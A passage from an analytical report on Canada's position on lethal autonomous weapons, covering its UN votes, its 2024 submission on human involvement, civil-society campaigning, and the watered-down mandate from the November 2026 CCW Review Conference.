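Project Ploughshares put more weight on the United States. It inferred that Washington's preference for a flexible code of conduct explained at least part of Canada's ambiguity, and pointed to the two countries' partnership in NORAD, the joint air defence command, whose American head wanted to use new AI capabilities. Trudeau put the American partnership first in his lists for both Garneau and Joly, and Canada co-sponsored a text with Washington, but no published document shows that he gave up on a ban for this reason. Canada had also been willing to differ from Washington on AI when it and France pressed ahead with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum on responsible uses of the technology, despite initial American opposition. Loyalty to the United States might explain which proposal Canada signed, but it would not explain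 why Canada said nothing at a meeting where American diplomats spoke.

Project Ploughshares also inferred, tentatively, that the foreign and defence departments disagreed. The magazine wrote that the defence department was "perhaps keener" to keep its options open. The government's insistence on freedom for military research is consistent with this, but it does not show which department wanted that freedom.

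Thin staffing would better explain the silence. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares later told the House of Commons defence committee that there was "an issue of resources and capacity" at both departments, according to openparliament.ca. She followed the subject closely, but this was an outsider's opinion, and she gave no staffing figures in that answer.

The well-documented consensus rule explains why there was no treaty, but not why Canada didn't ask for one, since Austria faced the same obstacle and kept pressing. Canada's officials had said in the commentary that they thought it too early to call for any particular outcome. Martin calls this kind of position "studied ambiguity" and considers it understandable in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a later argument for a binding treaty. The officials' view probably explains Canada's inaction better than the pandemic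 or a shortage of staff does, because diplomats who believe it is too early to ask for a ban have little reason to lobby for one.

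## What Canada has done since late 2022

Canada became more visible in the diplomacy on autonomous weapons from late 2022, although its foreign minister no longer had written orders to advance a ban. Canada mostly supported non-binding statements and resolutions.

### Votes, statements and working papers

In autumn 2022 Canada supported a joint statement on lethal autonomous weapons systems at the UN General Assembly. The next year it signed a US-led declaration on military AI, according to *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026).

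On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on these weapons, with Canada's support. The resolution asked governments for their views and the Secretary-General for a report on them. In its 2024 submission for that report, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Canada praised the resolution for stressing international humanitarian law and for reinforcing a "two-track approach", which would prohibit some weapons and regulate others. Canada wished the resolution had gone further on algorithmic bias, the tendency of some software to make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. It also noted that the resolution called the CCW's expert group the "central and unique forum" for the subject, which left the main decisions with a body that decides by consensus.

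The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single government can block a resolution. On 2 December 2024 it passed resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Canada voted in favour, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) explained that the resolution created a new forum under UN auspices to discuss the weapons. The forum had no mandate to negotiate. Canada's delegate spoke there in 2025, according to the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

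The later resolutions came closer to asking for a treaty, and Canada's votes on them are harder to establish. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes one that calls on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), but how Canada voted is unconfirmed.

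On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Canada did not, but it is not clear whether it voted in favour.

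Martin credits Canada with working papers in Geneva on algorithmic bias and on how to build regulation around international humanitarian law, and considers its part in the expert group substantive. But Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares told MPs that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" and had not "really contributed much", according to openparliament.ca. They agree on the outcome, though, as Martin also finds that Canada avoided any concrete support for negotiating new binding obligations.

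### The 2024 submission

Canada's submission to the Secretary-General explains how Canada could oppose these weapons without seeking a treaty. Officials argued that complying with existing international humanitarian law implies that a weapon must always keep "a degree of human involvement" and that humans must remain accountable for its use. By this argument, a weapon that could operate without human control and accountability would already be illegal.

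Because the officials defined a fully autonomous weapon as one without appropriate human involvement, a treaty banning such weapons would only prohibit something that is already unlawful. They accepted that a binding instrument was one option, but found it "unclear at this stage" what gaps in the law it would fill. Canada could therefore keep its stated opposition to the weapons and still see no pressing need for the treaty that campaigners wanted.

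They listed some principles that Canada would support if other states agreed. One, much like the March 2022 proposal, would prohibit weapons that no one could use lawfully. Another would require autonomous weapons to keep an appropriate level of human involvement. This would matter more, but only once states had settled what "appropriate" meant. The rest concerned updating national policies and voluntarily exchanging information about legal reviews.

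The first step is the weak point, because no treaty rule explicitly states how much a human must be involved in each attack. Canada's officials inferred a requirement for human involvement and conceded that states had not yet agreed on what it means. They proposed seeking consensus on it next, so that states could decide how to distinguish fully autonomous weapons from lawful ones. But if governments disagree about what the law requires, the law has a gap that a treaty could fill.

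The government reasonably answers that states should work out the content of a rule before choosing its legal form. That would be more persuasive if Canada had itself proposed what the rule should require. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer writing for Mines Action Canada, summarises one proposal, by the researchers Roff and Moyes. Their version of meaningful human control requires a predictable system, information the operator can trust, someone able to step in and stop the weapon, and human accountability if something goes wrong. Canada's officials discussed predictability and accountability at some length but did not say whether anyone must be able to stop an attack once it has begun.

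For enforcement, the officials relied on the legal review that Canada conducts of every new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. This review may well prevent Canada from acquiring an unlawful weapon, but it doesn't stop a foreign government from approving its own weapon after a review that applies a looser idea of human involvement.

### Is existing law enough?

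Martin says that the International Committee of the Red Cross and a growing number of legal academics and policy makers believe weapons with little or no human supervision cannot comply in all circumstances with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Canada's officials had said much the same about weapons without human control. But the Red Cross concludes that states need new binding rules for these weapons, whereas Canada's officials asked what such rules would add. The best answer is that a general duty to spare civilians lets each army decide for itself how much supervision is enough, which a specific rule would prevent.

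In a July 2026 brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, the legal scholar Martin urged Canada to back negotiations on the rolling text, the draft elements of an agreement that the expert group had been revising. He argued that the text already matched Canada's positions on human control and humanitarian law, and that many people saw that year's talks as the CCW's last chance to produce significant constraints. He added that armies had arguably already used AI targeting and autonomous weapons with very little meaningful human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

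Martin probably overstates how closely Canada's position matches the text. He credits Canada with insisting on "meaningful human control", the campaigners' standard, while the 2024 submission asks for "appropriate human involvement". If the match were as close as he says, the government would give up little by supporting the text. But a treaty built on the stricter phrase might bind the Canadian forces more tightly than their own policy does, which would give the government a practical reason to hesitate.

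Leah West, a professor at Carleton University and a former military officer and national-security lawyer, thinks the existing laws of war are adequate to hold people accountable. She told Reevely that people who give an AI system freedom to attack are responsible for the result, just as they are if they authorise a strike on information they know is flimsy, and that not understanding the system is no excuse. She said an officer who initials a strike order has "got to feel confident".

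West's argument is a good reply to the claim that nobody would be to blame when a machine kills unlawfully. It is weaker where a commander had sound reasons to trust a weapon that then failed, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a prosecutor might find neither. It also does not address the Red Cross's main concern, since punishing a commander afterwards does not help a weapon recognise a civilian. West shares some of that concern. She sees little risk where only combatants are in range, but says current systems are not ready for areas full of civilians.

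She also does not think armies will always obey the law. She generally trusts American commanders to do so, but conceded that a second strike on a suspected drug-smuggling boat off Venezuela, which killed survivors of the first, was a "very blatant violation". She expects that an international agreement will eventually limit AI-driven strikes, probably after "something catastrophic".

### The human in the loop

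Canada's defence AI strategy contains a firmer rule than any its diplomats have proposed abroad. Reevely quotes it as requiring that "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". Kened Sadiku, a spokesperson for the defence department, said a human can challenge biased data and be held accountable for the decision.

Taken literally, the strategy requires a person to authorise each use of force, which rules out a weapon that picks its own human targets while an operator only watches. This is much clearer than "appropriate human involvement", but some cases remain doubtful. For example, ships already carry defences that automatically fire at incoming missiles, and these would break the rule only if destroying a missile counts as lethal force.

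The rule is a policy, so a later government could change it without asking Parliament. According to Martin, Canada has enacted no meaningful domestic constraints on military AI or on developing autonomous weapons in Canada. The rule also does not determine what Canadian companies may sell. When Reevely asked Cohere, the country's best-known AI company, whether its contracts would keep its tools out of autonomous weapons, a spokesperson did not answer directly but said the company worked with allied governments operating under established legal and oversight systems.

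Military pressure on the rule is likely to grow. Daniel Araya of the Centre for International Governance Innovation told Reevely that AI is too fast for armies to let humans mediate the fighting, and he considers autonomous weapons inevitable. He still wants international limits on them and thinks Canada should mediate the talks. West accepts the point about speed but draws a different lesson, because two fully autonomous militaries fighting each other would be "another level of warfare".

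A human in the loop may also have little real control. Marijan pointed to the AI systems that suggest targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, where she said the number of suggested targets had risen from about 100 a year to 100 a day. If officers approve targets faster than they can check them, an army can formally comply with Canada's rule while the software effectively makes the choice.

### Mines Action Canada's pressure, 2023 to 2026

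Mines Action Canada had by then begun to campaign on those targeting systems too. Its *Pages tagged "Killer Robots"* lists "Lavender Haze", an April 2024 article by Erin Hunt about AI and the bombing of civilians in Gaza. The group worried about mistakes, harm to civilians and how such software can obscure who is accountable. These systems recommend targets and leave the attack to people, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily affect them.

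The campaign also returned to Parliament, with Hunt announcing a petition on 10 March 2023. That October Elizabeth May, the Green MP for Saanich—Gulf Islands, presented a petition in the House and linked it to a citizen campaign called "Stop Killer Robots" (openparliament.ca, 2023). It may well have been the same petition, but this is unconfirmed. The petitioners wanted Canada to work towards prohibiting the development, import and use of autonomous weapons at home, and to lead in developing international rules through the General Assembly (openparliament.ca, 2023). Working through the General Assembly would have avoided the CCW's consensus rule. May said she did not think the subject had come up in the House before, although Kennedy Stewart had asked a written question about it in 2018. No government response to the petition has come to light.

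From January to April 2025, teams of engineering students at the University of Ottawa looked for peaceful uses for commercial toy robots sold with pellet-firing turrets, then wrote manifestos from the robots' point of view. One team warned that "the more we design machines to hurt, the more we become comfortable with harm". In September, Hunt told delegates in Geneva that the students unanimously opposed autonomous weapons (Mines Action Canada 2025). Their unanimity is weak evidence of what young engineers in general think, because Mines Action Canada had designed the exercise to highlight the dangers. Hunt also urged states to begin negotiations, whether in the CCW or in another body.

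On 4 June 2026 the government published "AI for All", a national strategy that barely mentioned defence or weapons. In a response published by Mines Action Canada (2026), Hunt welcomed the focus on improving people's lives but called for a step Canada could take alone, a national law against developing, producing and using autonomous weapons "as soon as possible". She appealed to the government's economic aims. According to the strategy, 36 per cent of Canadians believed AI was harmful to society and half saw it as a threat to humanity, so the government needed more public trust if it wanted more people to use the technology. Hunt argued that reports of AI helping to select targets in Iran, where a bombing had killed more than 100 children at a school, would make that trust harder to build.

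That may be true, but Hunt gave no evidence that a Canadian ban would raise Canadians' trust in AI, particularly when the incidents she cited involved other countries' forces. Canada's landmine moratorium, which came before the treaty, better justifies her request. A national law would also give Canada's opposition to killer robots a legal force that the defence strategy lacks.

Parliament paid little attention to weapons in its work on AI that year. The House industry committee held the last meeting of its study of AI in Canadian industry on 16 June. Giuliani complained that autonomous weapons came up only once, in testimony from Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the 2017 letter to Trudeau with four others. Bengio told members that ethics and competitiveness in military AI did not conflict. He recommended training models to respect legal limits, regulating autonomous weapons, and cooperating internationally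 on the use of AI in war. The lack of discussion was perhaps natural for an industry committee, but the government's AI strategy had also largely omitted weapons.

### The rolling text and the November 2026 conference

In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The rolling text was the result. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will. Their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) calls the text a work in progress but "a sufficient basis" for the group to fulfil its mandate. By March 2026 more than 70 states held this position, over half of the treaty's members by Martin's calculation.

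There is no confirmation that Canada was one of them. In July, Martin was still urging it to "take a stand" in support of the rolling text, which suggests it had not joined.

On 5 September the expert group agreed on its final text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted it and calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Canada was not among the seven. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

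The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Because the CCW decides by consensus, these states still had to persuade Russia and the United States.

The bargaining ran past the scheduled end of the conference and into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Løvold (2026) describes it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wanted a treaty. Supporters first gave up the commitment to a legally binding protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus,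 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

States thus gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible agreement, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The outcome keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, which Canada's officials had long seen as the advantage of the CCW, but either country can still block a binding agreement there in 2028.

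No record has been found of what Canada said at the conference or whether it was one of the 98 states. Løvold does not mention Canada in his account of the final bargaining, much of which took place in private. He blames Russia and the United States for weakening the mandate.
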